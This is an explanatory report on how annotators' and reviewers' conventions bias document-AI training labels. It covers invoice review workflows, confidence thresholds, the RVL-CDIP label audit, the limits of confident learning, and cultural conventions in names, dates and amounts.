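# Labelling bias in document AI: how annotators' and reviewers' assumptions enter training data

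## Document AI and the points where people judge its data

Document AI is software that turns documents such as invoices, contracts and land registers into data that other programs can use. Its models learn largely from examples that people have labelled, for instance by marking a page as an invoice, a string of digits as the invoice number, or an email as relevant to a lawsuit. Labelling bias occurs when the labels deviate consistently in one direction from the answers the system is meant to learn. The model then learns the bias along with the task.

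Annotators label documents or parts of documents. Reviewers check those labels or correct a model's output, and their corrections often become labels for the model's next version. The target is the answer the system is meant to learn, which its stated purpose determines.

Most systems begin with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the page image into text and records each word's position, though newer vision-language models go straight from the image to an answer. A splitter cuts a scanned bundle into separate documents, a classifier names the type of each one, and an extractor pulls out fields such as the total or the due date. Google Cloud has offered separate models for all of these jobs, and one for summaries. Other systems answer questions about a document or assess its relevance to a legal case. The label is a category for classification and relevance, and a value with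 its place on the page for extraction. Summaries and answers rarely have one correct wording that could serve as a label.

### One invoice, from field list to retraining

Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes the usual way to organise human review. Confidence filters limit which documents people see, managers assign tasks to pools of "labelers", and the software reports statistics for each labeler. Google Cloud has since discontinued the service, with January 16, 2025 as its last day, and refers customers to partner firms. UiPath, which sells office automation software, runs a close equivalent called Document Understanding, and its manuals explain how corrections reach the training data. Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives in Document Understanding as a scan.

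Before anyone labels this invoice, someone has already made a judgement about it by deciding which fields exist and what they mean. UiPath's *Training high performing models* tells customers to settle this with the owner of the business process (for invoices, whoever runs accounts payable) while reviewing at least 20 randomly chosen samples together. The meeting takes an hour and often needs repeating a few days later, once ambiguous cases have turned up, and a list of ten fields may grow to fifteen.

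On some invoices the vendor's name appears only inside a logo, so annotators may take the name from the payment slip at the bottom instead. The company named there is often the vendor, but it can be a parent or an affiliate. UiPath's remedy is to create separate fields for the vendor and the payee. A team that keeps a single field has also made a decision, perhaps without noticing, and every later label will follow it.

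In the next step, the first labelling, the annotator starts with pre-annotations, which are labels suggested by a model. According to UiPath's *Document Understanding User Guide for Automation Cloud Dedicated*, specialised models underline their predicted values as soon as someone uploads the documents. The annotator confirms each suggestion or selects different text, and only confirmed fields train the model. But one button confirms everything on the document at once and can also mark all the empty fields as missing. If the model overlooked a purchase order number, a hasty click can record that the invoice has none. For a related product, UiPath's *Validating extraction predictions* advises against using the confirm-all button unless the user has carefully reviewed each value.

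Research teams can put more labour into their datasets. For *VRDU*, a benchmark built from political advertising invoices and registration forms, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 30 annotators draw a box around every field, with previously annotated documents for reference. Three experts then checked the results. A single page with fewer than 20 fields took six to eight minutes. The experts' corrected version became the gold standard, the labels that everyone afterwards treats as correct. The experts could see the annotators' labels as they corrected them, so even here the second judgement wasn't independent of the first.

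Once trained, the model returns a value for each field of the invoice and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. UiPath recommends treating the score as a measure of how closely the input resembles the training data, and warns against reading 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right. The score can therefore be high even when the model repeats a labelling bias. For example, if the training labels regularly gave the parent company as the vendor, the model can make the same error on a similar invoice with high confidence.

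How well a confidence score separates correct values from wrong ones depends heavily on how it is computed. The standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two vision-language models to state their own confidence on invoices and advertising forms, and the results on this measure were between 0.55 and 0.74. Asking the model five times and counting how often it gave the same answer worked no better, because many of its errors were systematic and recurred each time. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) found similar scores on invoices, 0.69 to 0.74, with the much older model GPT-4o.

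A system now in government use in Bangladesh, which drafts records from handwritten land registers, did far better. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, used the lowest probability that the model gave to any token (a fragment of text) in a field, and reached 0.92 to 0.97. Their model had trained on about 130,000 pages of the same kinds of record, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because a misread digit is often not the first one, and the same model's probability for the first token alone performed close to chance on the registers' index pages.

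Someone must then choose the confidence threshold, the score below which an output goes to a person. Rossum, another vendor of document software, sets it at 97.5% by default and lets customers change it, but warns that a lower threshold lets more mistakes through. In a more principled method from Jin and colleagues, the operator first sets a limit on errors, say 10% of the accepted fields, and then uses a separate set of labelled documents to find a threshold that keeps errors within that limit. This method cleared at most 7% of fields for automatic approval when it used the models' own confidence signals, and 49 to 72% when it used a score that also drew on legibility, position on the page, content rules and a second model's reading.

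In the land-record system, a person looks at every page, but only for a quick check if every field has a confidence score of at least 0.99 and no validation rule has raised a warning. Munim and colleagues tested the confidence rule on index pages from villages that the model had not seen in training. The rule sent 53% of the pages to the quick check, and all but 19 of those 2,702 pages (99.3%) were correct in every field. In 5 of the 15 villages, the figure was below 99%. The reference labels were transcriptions that data-entry staff had typed during earlier digitisation work, so a habit those typists shared would count as correct, and a model that had learned it would score well.

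A threshold also can't flag a field that the model failed to extract, however it is set, because that field has no confidence score. Partly for this reason, UiPath treats confidence as a last resort and prefers business rules, such as requiring that net amount plus tax equal the total and that the invoice number be present. Such rules are very good at catching a misread amount. They are much less effective against a label with the wrong meaning, because a parent company's name, for example, is still a valid name when it is the wrong one to label.

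If the model gives the vendor name on an invoice a low confidence score, the invoice goes to a reviewer, who sees the model's value beside the scan and accepts or changes it. The reviewer is trying to get the invoice paid, and that affects what they record. For example, if the invoice number appears on all five pages, the reviewer validates it only on the first page and leaves the other four occurrences unlabelled. An annotator preparing training data would have marked all five.

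Managers can monitor this work through the dashboard in UiPath's *Monitor*, which shows each reviewer's handling time and "validator output accuracy", a measure based on the number of fields the reviewer left unmodified. The name is misleading because a reviewer would score very well whether they accepted every suggestion unread or carefully checked easy documents.

The software then stores the correction. For each corrected field, UiPath's *Retrain extractors* lists the predicted value and the corrected value, and for each document it lists the username of the person who validated it. An audit of reviewers would need this record, but UiPath deletes the collected documents after 90 days. Someone makes the last human judgement in the chain by deciding whether to use each collected document for training, send it back for more annotation, or exclude it. The screen can filter for corrected fields,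 which makes it easy to check the values the reviewer changed and skip those the reviewer accepted. But all the annotations in a document chosen for training are marked as confirmed, including any wrong values the reviewer accepted.

Retraining closes the circle, and products differ in how they do it:

| Product | What happens to a correction |
|---|---|
| UiPath Document Understanding | A person selects corrected documents, which join the original training set |
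| Rossum | The model trains on manually checked documents |
| Microsoft AI Builder (preview feature) | The customer sets a condition, such as a total scoring below 0.7, for storing documents; a person tags them and retrains the model |
| SAP Document AI, "instant learning" | The correction serves as an example in the language model's prompt for later documents |
| UiPath's product for unstructured documents | The model does not learn from it; people revise the prompt and use the labels to measure accuracy |

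UiPath's *Document Understanding release notes* (2025) date the general release of its retraining feature to August 5, 2025. Rossum explains its own policy by saying that training on the model's earlier predictions would create a feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes the labels for its successor. The later section on retraining considers whether a human check is enough to break that loop. Microsoft's *Continuously improve your model (preview)* uses the 0.7 condition as its worked example. Under that condition, new training documents are mainly ones unlike the model's earlier training data.

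SAP's method is the quickest to take effect. Tan, Magnani and Klaghstan, who work at SAP, describe a demonstration in which the system confused a sports federation's full name with its acronym. After one manual correction, it handled the next such document properly. One reviewer's preference can evidently spread just as fast. The method in the last row of the table is not quite immune to biased labels, because people who rewrite a prompt until the output matches the labels will carry any bias in those labels into the prompt.

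### Noise, bias and legitimate disagreement

Different kinds of labelling errors need different remedies. A typist who occasionally swaps two digits of an invoice number produces label noise. These slips are random, so if three people type the same number, a majority vote will usually correct the error.

Label bias does not average out over many documents. Wang and colleagues report that their annotators sometimes left off the last line of a television station's address. This error always shortens the address, so no opposite errors offset it, and a model trained on enough such labels would learn to stop a line early. If most of the annotators share the habit, a majority vote will select the short address as the correct label.

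In a legitimate disagreement, nobody has made a mistake. For example, an accounts payable clerk would call a utility bill an invoice because the clerk pays both, while a colleague who tracks electricity consumption needs other fields from the bill and would want a separate category. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and treats disagreement that comes from the task itself as signal worth recording. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error when the annotator's reason for it is invalid, such as carelessness or a misread instruction.

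Both works are about language tasks and preference judgements, where people's values often decide the answer. Disagreements over business documents are usually easier to settle, since an organisation can state what it wants the data for. On the utility bill question, UiPath advises treating the two as one type if the business needs the same fields from both, and as two types otherwise. Once the organisation has decided, one of the two answers is an error. Persistent disagreement over a document category is therefore often a sign that nobody has decided what the data is for.

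A chance-corrected agreement score measures how much people's labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is a poor measure of bias, because thirty annotators who all leave out the last line of an address would still agree perfectly.

### What goes into a label

Survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the idea over to labelling. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

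$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ the error that comes from the item's own difficulty, $\rho_i$ the annotator's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the passing effect of fatigue or distraction. Document work needs two further ingredients, the organisation's conventions and the model's suggestion:

label = target + shared convention + individual tendency + effect of the model's suggestion + chance

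Difficulty has no term of its own here. A faded or ambiguous page matters mainly because it gives habit, suggestion and luck more room.

An invented electricity bill illustrates the sum. The current charges are $80, and another $40 is carried forward from last month, including a $5 late fee. The company wants to track its monthly energy costs, so the target is $80. But the office has always recorded the amount due, which adds $40. One reviewer habitually leaves out late fees, which subtracts $5. The model, trained on the office's past labels, suggests $120, and the reviewer accepts it, which adds the $5 back. Chance adds nothing in this example, so the label is $120, which is $40 too high but matches what everyone else in the office would have entered.

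The sum is a guide to thinking and shouldn't be fitted to data. Its terms can be added when the label is an amount, but not when it is a category such as "invoice". With categories, each influence makes some labels more likely and others less likely, and the report covers models for this later. The terms are also not independent. In the example of the bill, the suggestion mattered only because this reviewer would otherwise have entered something else.

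Each term needs its own comparison. Giving the same reviewer the same bill twice, far enough apart that they forget it, shows the effect of chance. Giving it to two reviewers shows their individual tendencies, and hiding the suggestion from some of them shows its effect. None of these comparisons would reveal the $40, because the whole office shares that convention. To find it, someone has to check what the company wanted the number for.

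## How categories and guidelines carry an organisation's conventions

Someone could have checked the electricity bill's label against its stated purpose, but many document datasets have no stated purpose. The best-documented case is RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories that appeared in 2015 and became the standard test for document classifiers. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report a check of every label in the dataset. They also surveyed 34 papers with results on RVL-CDIP and found that 23 used no other dataset to test classification, so any conventions in its labels have spread widely through this research.

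### Sixteen categories without definitions

RVL-CDIP's pages come from internal files that US tobacco companies had to publish under a 1998 legal settlement. The dataset's creators took their categories from the records that accompanied the archive, partly because each of the 16 had at least 25,000 documents. They warned that the records had "missing or erroneous tags", but they published no definitions of the categories, so there was no written rule for whether a cheque counted as an invoice or a handwritten letter counted as a letter.

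No one documented who originally assigned the categories, either. Larson and Leach think it was probably staff at the University of California library that hosts the archive. Older sources attribute the records to the tobacco companies instead. In *Building a Test Collection for Complex Document Information Processing*, which describes the larger collection from which RVL-CDIP takes its pages, Lewis, Agam and colleagues (2006) write that the industry created the records by examining the paper originals. Schmidt, Butter and Rider also attribute the records to the companies in their 2002 article on building the library, which is one of Larson and Leach's two sources for the claim about its staff. The library indexed some other tobacco collections and tidied the companies' records, so its staff may have affected some labels, but they probably didn't choose most of them.

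The archive combines the files of seven organisations that didn't share a filing system. Lewis (2007) notes in *Data Elements in Version 1 of the IIT Complex Document Information Processing*, a guide to the records, that the document types "vary from company to company" and seem to mix physical format with genre. RVL-CDIP's labels still mix the two. "Handwritten" and "file folder" describe what a page looks like, while "budget" and "resume" describe what it is for, so a handwritten budget fits two labels. The companies' records allowed a document to have a primary type and secondary ones, and Lewis counted about 9.4 million type entries for 6.9 million documents, but RVL-CDIP allows only one label per page.

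### Two years of checking

Larson and Leach had to write the missing definitions before they could look for errors. They read 1,000 training pages from each category and wrote criteria based on the kinds of document they found. Seven undergraduate volunteers then went through all 400,000 pages over about two years, in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. For each page, the volunteer answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it met that category's criteria. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers.

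In this dependent review, the volunteers always knew the existing label and had to decide whether to overturn it, which probably favoured the old labels. Larson and Leach acknowledge that the uneven rechecking also favoured them, since a wrongly accepted label was less likely to be rechecked than a wrongly rejected one.

Even so, they judged 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. Of all the pages in the dataset, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit two or more. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters.

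Many of the errors also have a direction. Of the 3,878 letters that received a new label, 83.9% became memos. Larson and Leach report similarly lopsided figures for other categories, but a fairer test of direction is to look at the traffic the other way as well:

| Original label | Share of labels in error | Most common correction | Same correction in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 31.3% | 3,253 became memos | 92 memos became letters |
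| Invoice | 14.9% | 1,846 became budgets | 1,499 budgets became invoices |
| Scientific publication | 4.5% | 548 became news articles | 544 news articles became scientific publications |

Only the first row shows a strong lean in one direction. Whoever made the records labelled memos as letters about 35 times as often as they labelled letters as memos. In the other two rows, the total errors in each direction are nearly equal. Label noise would produce this pattern, but so would two companies that consistently followed opposite rules.

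Because of these errors, a high score on RVL-CDIP partly reflects agreement with wrong labels. The best published result is 98.8%, so that model disagreed with the labels of about 480 of the 40,000 test documents. Larson and Leach assigned a different category to 1,166 of those documents. By their criteria, the model must have matched at least 686 wrong labels.

### Why error-detection software missed most of it

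Few organisations can spend two years rereading their data, but some methods look for label errors automatically. One of the best known is confident learning, which flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

A model first trains on the existing labels and then gives each page it has not trained on a probability for every category. Next comes a threshold for each category *j*, which is the average probability of *j* among the pages that people labelled *j*:

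$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of pages labelled *j*, and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the model's probability that page *x* belongs to *j*. If a page labelled "letter" has a probability for "memo" that reaches the memo threshold, the method marks it as suspect. It then counts the suspect pages for each pair of categories, uses the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flags those most likely to be wrong.

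Confident learning works well for accidental errors. Suppose an office has 100 memos on headed paper, and its clerks file 90 as memos and 10, by accident, as letters. The model learns that such pages are nearly always memos, so the method correctly flags the 10 filed as letters. Now suppose the clerks believe that anything on headed paper is a letter, and they file 90 of the same pages as letters and 10 as memos. The model learns that such pages are letters, so the method flags the 10 correct labels and misses the 90 wrong ones. In both cases the same calculation finds the minority labels, but whether those labels are mistaken depends on how the office wanted the pages filed, which the data doesn't show.

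Some pages in RVL-CDIP are only placeholders with the notice "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set, including the 11 with a different label. Of these placeholders, a label check based on any of the models could flag only those 11, and it would suggest changing their labels to "advertisement", which is just as wrong.

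Larson and Leach measured this failure by running confident learning on the test pages with eleven models. In their review, they had judged 11.8% of these labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning gave estimates of 2.0 to 6.0%, depending on the model, and flagged between 10.5 and 22.8% of the labels they had disputed. Of the pages it flagged, 40 to 57% had a disputed label. A cruder rule, which flags every page where the model's first choice differs from the label, still missed more than 60% of the disputed labels.

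LayoutLMv3, which uses the text, layout and page image together, was the most accurate of the eleven models but caught the fewest errors. On the 1,166 relabelled test pages, it predicted the old label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16% of the time. A much simpler model based on word frequencies predicted the old label on 57% of those pages. LayoutLMv3 had apparently learned the filing habits more thoroughly.

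The lack of a correct category for many of these pages can't account for most of the failure. Confident learning assumes that every page has one, but Larson and Leach found that the method caught errors at about the same rate whether or not one existed. A better objection is that they scored the method against their own criteria, and another team's criteria would have given different numbers. They also say that their general claim about confident learning rests on one dataset, but the reasoning about the 100 memos applies to any method that judges labels by a model trained on them, whatever the dataset.

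### How a stamp reveals the filing system

In RVL-CDIP, identification codes on the pages can help a model reproduce filing errors that should be hard to reproduce from appearance alone, such as a memo filed as a letter that looks like any other memo. The codes were added to the companies' pages during the litigation and are usually Bates numbers, which lawyers use to index evidence. Larson and Leach found them on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. They then trained a classifier only on features of the codes, such as their position, format and first few characters, and the categories of the pages with the nearest numbers. It chose the right one of the 16 labels 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. CLIP, a general vision-language model not trained on RVL-CDIP, was right 44% of the time from the whole page.

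Larson and Leach could not establish why the codes are so informative, but they suggest that documents of the same kind were filed together and numbered consecutively. Lewis had similarly observed in 2007 that staff often numbered documents in the order they came out of a box or cabinet, and that researchers used neighbouring numbers to find related material. A code can therefore help identify which company, and even which box or cabinet, a page came from. Because the companies categorised documents differently, it probably also helps identify whose convention applied.

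When Larson and Leach whited out the codes on the test pages, models that use only the page image lost 12 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on pages that fit no category, fit several or remained doubtful, but 2 to 4 points on the other pages. These models had relied on the codes mainly where the content of the page did not support its label. Image models trained on corrected labels lost at most 1.5 points without the codes.

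The "handwritten" category may be the clearest trace of a single organisation's conventions. In the sample, 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages began with the digit 5, compared with 20% across all categories. One company probably used "handwritten" as a document type while the others filed their handwritten pages by content, though Larson and Leach don't draw this conclusion. The corrections fit this explanation, since the review moved 1,772 pages into "handwritten" from other categories, including 449 from scientific reports and 370 from budgets.

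A model trained on such labels learns a narrower category than handwritten pages. Larson and Leach tested this with 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them recent, including 176 handwritten ones. Three versions of LayoutLMv3 trained on the original labels recognised between 16 and 31% of the handwritten pages. With corrected training labels, the figure was 93%. Larson and Leach labelled the new pages by their own criteria, which gives the corrected models some advantage, but they included only unambiguous examples, and few people would dispute whether such a page is handwritten. The same retraining raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on RVL-CDIP's own test pages by only 2.7 points. Most of the damage didn't show up there because the test labels followed the same filing habits as the training labels.

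### What the audit had to assume

Larson and Leach had no statement of purpose to check the labels against, so they had to make their own rules. Cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", though there is no good argument for either label, since a cheque is a payment rather than a plan or a bill. The team found that cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages they had reviewed and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so they made it a rule to label cheques as budget documents.

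That is also a convention, and it affects the error rates for individual categories much more than the overall rate. If 3.8% holds for all 25,000 invoice pages, about 950 of them are cheques, which could account for half of the 1,846 invoices that became budgets. Under the opposite rule, those 950 pages would have been correct and about 2,200 budget pages would have been wrong. The error rate would have fallen by up to 4 percentage points for invoices and risen by up to 9 for budgets, while the overall rate of 10.5% would have changed by only about 0.3 points.

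The boundary between letters and memos is a bigger worry, and Larson and Leach say it is the one another team would be most likely to draw differently. The volunteers themselves did not always agree (their chance-corrected agreement on a sample of pages was 0.74). If every letter they changed to a memo had been correctly labelled as a letter, the overall error rate would drop by 0.8 points, to 9.7%. It would remain high mostly because so many pages fit no category.

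A more basic limitation is that assigning each type of document to its most common category keeps the number of errors as low as possible. Larson and Leach say that their criteria describe what each category contains, and that they did not try to recover what its inventors meant. Where the dataset was consistent, they adopted its practice, so a convention that every company followed would never count as an error. Similarly, nobody could have found the extra $40 on the electricity bill by comparing labels within the office. The 10.5% measures how often the labels depart from the dataset's usual practice, not whether that practice suits anyone who wants to use the classifier.

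### Forms that nobody defined

The same problem occurs when labels mark fields within a page. FUNSD is a set of 199 forms taken from RVL-CDIP's "form" category, in which annotators marked each piece of text as a header, a question, an answer or "other" and linked the questions to their answers. Its creators conceded that "there is no exact definition" of a form. Vu and Nguyen (2020), in *Revising FUNSD Dataset for Key-Value Detection in Document Images*, reviewed the annotations and found inconsistencies that resulted from this lack of definition. Some boxes enclosed a whole block of text, others a line or a single word. Annotators applied the label "header" to real headings, but also to a company logo and to text such as "MEDIA" in an advertising form, where the annotator apparently needed a middle link between a question and its sub-questions.

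Some of this is carelessness, and Vu and Nguyen also corrected typing errors and misplaced boxes. The problem with "header", however, comes from the categories themselves. An annotator who has only questions and answers to describe a three-level form must use some label outside its intended meaning, and "header" was available.

Their new rule labels the last item in any chain of linked text as the answer, everything before it as a question, and text with no links as "other". Headers are no longer a separate class. This is as much a convention as the rule about cheques, but it is better justified, because Vu and Nguyen knew they wanted the data to train a model to find questions and their answers. The distinction between a heading and a question matters little for that task. Someone who wanted to reconstruct a form's sections would have lost information they needed.

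The labels in *CommonForms* (Barrow, 2025) come from thousands of organisations that did not know about the dataset. Barrow wanted to train models to find the places on a page where someone should be able to type, tick or sign. Instead of paying annotators, Barrow collected PDF forms from the web and took the labels from the fillable fields their makers had already inserted. Filtering reduced about 8 million PDFs to roughly 55,000 documents with more than 450,000 pages.

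The makers had followed different practices:

- Some made the boxes under "For official use only" fillable, and others left them as plain print.
- Where a printed form asks people to circle all the answers that apply, some added tick boxes, but many added nothing.
- A signature line might have a signature field, an ordinary text field, or no field because the organisation wanted ink.

None of these choices is necessarily a mistake. A council that expects its own staff to complete the official section by hand has no reason to make it fillable for the public. The label becomes wrong only when someone reuses the form to train a model to place fields. If most form makers leave such boxes out, the model will learn to omit them too, and an office that wants them will have to add them manually every time.

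Barrow calls the inconsistencies an adverse training signal and accepts them for the sake of a large dataset. The larger of the two resulting models reached an average precision of 81 out of 100. In side-by-side examples, both models found fields more reliably than Adobe Acrobat, which is good evidence that the labels are usable. The score is harder to interpret because the test pages come from the same web forms and have the same inconsistencies. A model therefore loses points for finding an official-use box that the form's maker had left out.

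### Records, instructions and clients

The tobacco companies' indexes and the web forms' fields are both administrative records that were later reused as labels. Hospital billing codes are the most consequential example. After a patient leaves hospital, a coder reads the documents and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and treatments, largely so that the hospital can claim payment. Researchers then use the codes as the correct answers when they train models to identify diagnoses in the text. If the doctor mentioned a condition but the coder had no reason to bill for it, the training data labels the patient as not having it. These omissions all bias the labels in the same direction, so a larger dataset would not remove the bias.

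Written guidelines are the usual remedy for undefined categories, and the RVL-CDIP audit could not have started without them. But annotators can learn more from a guideline's examples than its author intends. If every sample invoice has its total at the bottom right, an annotator in a hurry may look there first and record a subtotal instead.

A guideline also improves only if the people who use it can get it changed. Larson and Leach revised their criteria during the two years of checking whenever the volunteers found pages that the criteria did not settle. Annotators who work for an outside client may have no such influence, because the client decides the categories.

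It is partly right that the client's conventions shape the labels, because the client knows what the data is for. Problems arise when the client has not thought about a distinction, as with an invoice that has a single field for vendor and payee. If the contract rewards speed and the guideline doesn't cover the case, the annotator may pick one of the two names, and colleagues who ask what to do will probably be told to do the same.

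## How annotators' cultural assumptions enter labels, and what majority voting does to them

Some conventions, such as how to write a date or which part of a name is the surname, are habits that annotators learned long ago rather than from the client or the office. Few annotators think of these habits as choices. The people who write guidelines often leave them out because they don't think of their own habits as choices either.

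### Fields that look objective

On a form with separate fields for "first name" and "last name", an annotator who goes by position will swap the given name and surname of an applicant who signs as Nguyen Van An. Vietnamese names begin with the family name, so Nguyen is the surname and An is the given name. The same annotator may label García as a middle name in María García López, although García and López are both surnames. Many Indonesians have only one name, so some annotators will leave one field empty and others will enter the name in both.

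Honorifics and addresses cause similar trouble. "Md." at the start of a Bangladeshi name is usually short for Mohammad, but an annotator elsewhere may mistake it for a title and delete it. In a German address the house number comes after the street name, so an annotator who expects it first may read it as a flat number. Most British addresses have no correct value for a "state" field, so annotators will enter a county, a country or nothing.

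Amounts are riskier because the mistake can pass the usual checks. Germans separate thousands with a full stop and decimals with a comma, and the British do the reverse. Suppose a German invoice shows 10.000 net, 1.900 tax and 11.900 in total, in whole euros. An annotator who reads the stops as decimal points records 10, 1.9 and 11.9. Checking that net plus tax equals the total won't catch this, because 10 plus 1.9 is 11.9. The same check would catch the error on an invoice with 1.000 net, 190 tax and 1.190 in total, because the tax has no stop to misread.

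### A British invoice dated 03/04/2026

Suppose a British company sends its suppliers' invoices to thirty annotators who grew up with month-first dates. One invoice is dated 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain, but all thirty annotators agree on the wrong date, 4 March. If the invoice allows 30 days for payment, a system that uses this label will calculate a due date of 3 April, the day the supplier issued the invoice.

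The annotators won't make this mistake with 25/04/2026, because there is no 25th month. In a 365-day year, 221 dates have a day above 12 and make sense only if the day comes first. Another 12, such as 04/04, are the same either way. The other 132, or 36%, become a different valid date when the day and month are swapped. If the invoices are spread evenly over the year, the annotators will get 64% of the dates right, and a manager who spot-checks a handful may well find no errors.

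A model trained on these labels would learn to read the month first unless the first number is above 12. As with the tobacco companies' filing habits, neither confident learning nor a test on the same annotators' labels would reveal much of the error. A check that the date exists would always pass. A rule against future invoice dates would catch some dates that the misreading moves later in the year, but none that it moves earlier.

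The supplier's address on the invoice, or a date such as 25/04 on another invoice from the same supplier, often shows whether the day or the month comes first. Separating reading from interpretation also helps. If annotators record the characters on the page, 03/04/2026, a later step can convert them to a standard date. Someone still has to choose the order for that conversion, but they can correct a wrong choice without relabelling any documents.

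### What tests of name detection have measured

These examples are based on how people write names, amounts and dates, and they don't show how often annotators mislabel them. The closest measurements are of software that finds personal names in documents to mask them.

In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) inserted thousands of names into 32 customer-service messages and ran three masking systems on the results. In one comparison, they matched given names common among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders with about equally frequent names of White Americans. Google's system missed 51% of the Asian and Pacific Islander names and 19% of the White ones. Amazon's missed 38% and 25%. Microsoft's open-source Presidio missed 29% and 26%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

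Nearly all the hardest names in this comparison had two letters, and many were also English words, such as "In", "My" and "Do". Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the systems did worse on Asian and Pacific Islander names than on White and Hispanic names of the same length in almost every case. In a separate matched comparison, however, Google's system missed more White names than Hispanic ones.

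The commercial vendors had not disclosed their training data, so Mansfield and colleagues could not say what caused the gaps. Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, got much closer to a cause by varying the names in the training data. They retrained NeuroNER, an open-source masking tool, on 1,000 hospital notes. In one version, they filled the notes with names from 16 lists that differed in gender, race and popularity. In the other, they filled the same notes with the most popular American names, which are mainly White people's names. They then tested both versions on different notes with new names:

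| Names in the training notes | Share of names found | Average distance of racial groups from their overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95.3% | 4.4 points |
| Diverse | 97.8% | 1.9 points |
| Popular | 86.5% | 6.5 points |

The test names came from the same 16 lists as the diverse training names, which gave the version trained on them some advantage. Still, the result is good evidence that the choice of names matters, because nothing else differed between the two retrained versions. It is not evidence of bad labelling, since the training labels were correct in both. Neither study measured how often annotators cut an unfamiliar name short or swap its parts, which a labelling team would most want to know.

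Newer systems still have this problem. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card for its Privacy Filter that the model may miss regional naming conventions and references with many honorifics, or mark the boundaries of such names inconsistently. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested Privacy Filter on 1,067 real American police reports, and it missed at least one name in 67% of them. Their own tool, bc2, which removes clues to race from reports before prosecutors read them, missed at least one name in 2%. These figures cover all names, so we can't tell from them how many of the misses involved unfamiliar conventions.

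### Tone, offence and suitability

Labelling a complaint as rude depends much more on the reader than labelling the date on an invoice, which has a right answer that someone can look up. Most of the research on such judgements concerns social media posts, so it applies to letters and complaints only by analogy.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then questioned them about their beliefs. On the five posts with anti-Black content, Black annotators gave an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators 3.59. Attitudes mattered much more than race, as annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the beliefs accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571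 posts, found an association in the same direction.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language comments, and every comment had at least three annotators from each region. Some comments split the regions evenly. For example, most annotators in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a remark about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. A company that hired annotators only in one region could therefore get the opposite label from a company that hired only in another.

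But people in the same region hardly agreed with each other either. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them. With so little agreement and as few as three annotators per region, some of the even splits are probably due to chance, especially as Davani and colleagues singled out the comments with the largest disagreements. They had also chosen half of the comments as likely to be contentious, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

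Annotators could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. This is surprising because the comments were in English. Annotators in some places may be more reluctant to admit confusion. If so, their guesses go into the dataset as ordinary labels.

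POPQUORN is the closest of these studies to document work because it includes business emails from the energy company Enron. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 506 Americans rate the politeness of 3,718 emails from 1 to 5, as if each came from a colleague. People aged 50 to 54 rated the emails 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. Black annotators rated them 0.13 points higher than White annotators did, and graduates rated them about 0.14 points lower than people with only a high school education did.

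These differences by age and race are small compared with the effect of wording. Other participants had rewritten many of the emails to make them more polite, and the average rating was 2.8 for the originals and 3.6 for the rewritten versions. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Pei and Jurgens's model accounts for differences between emails but treats each annotator's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 separate people. A few unusually generous raters in one age group could therefore look like an effect of age.

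Pei and Jurgens also ran a reading test in which 459 people highlighted the answer to a question in a passage, a task that resembles field extraction. Scores again varied with background. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high school education. Most people found the right answer but highlighted too much text around it, so part of the variation may reflect different ideas about where an answer ends, which an instruction could settle.

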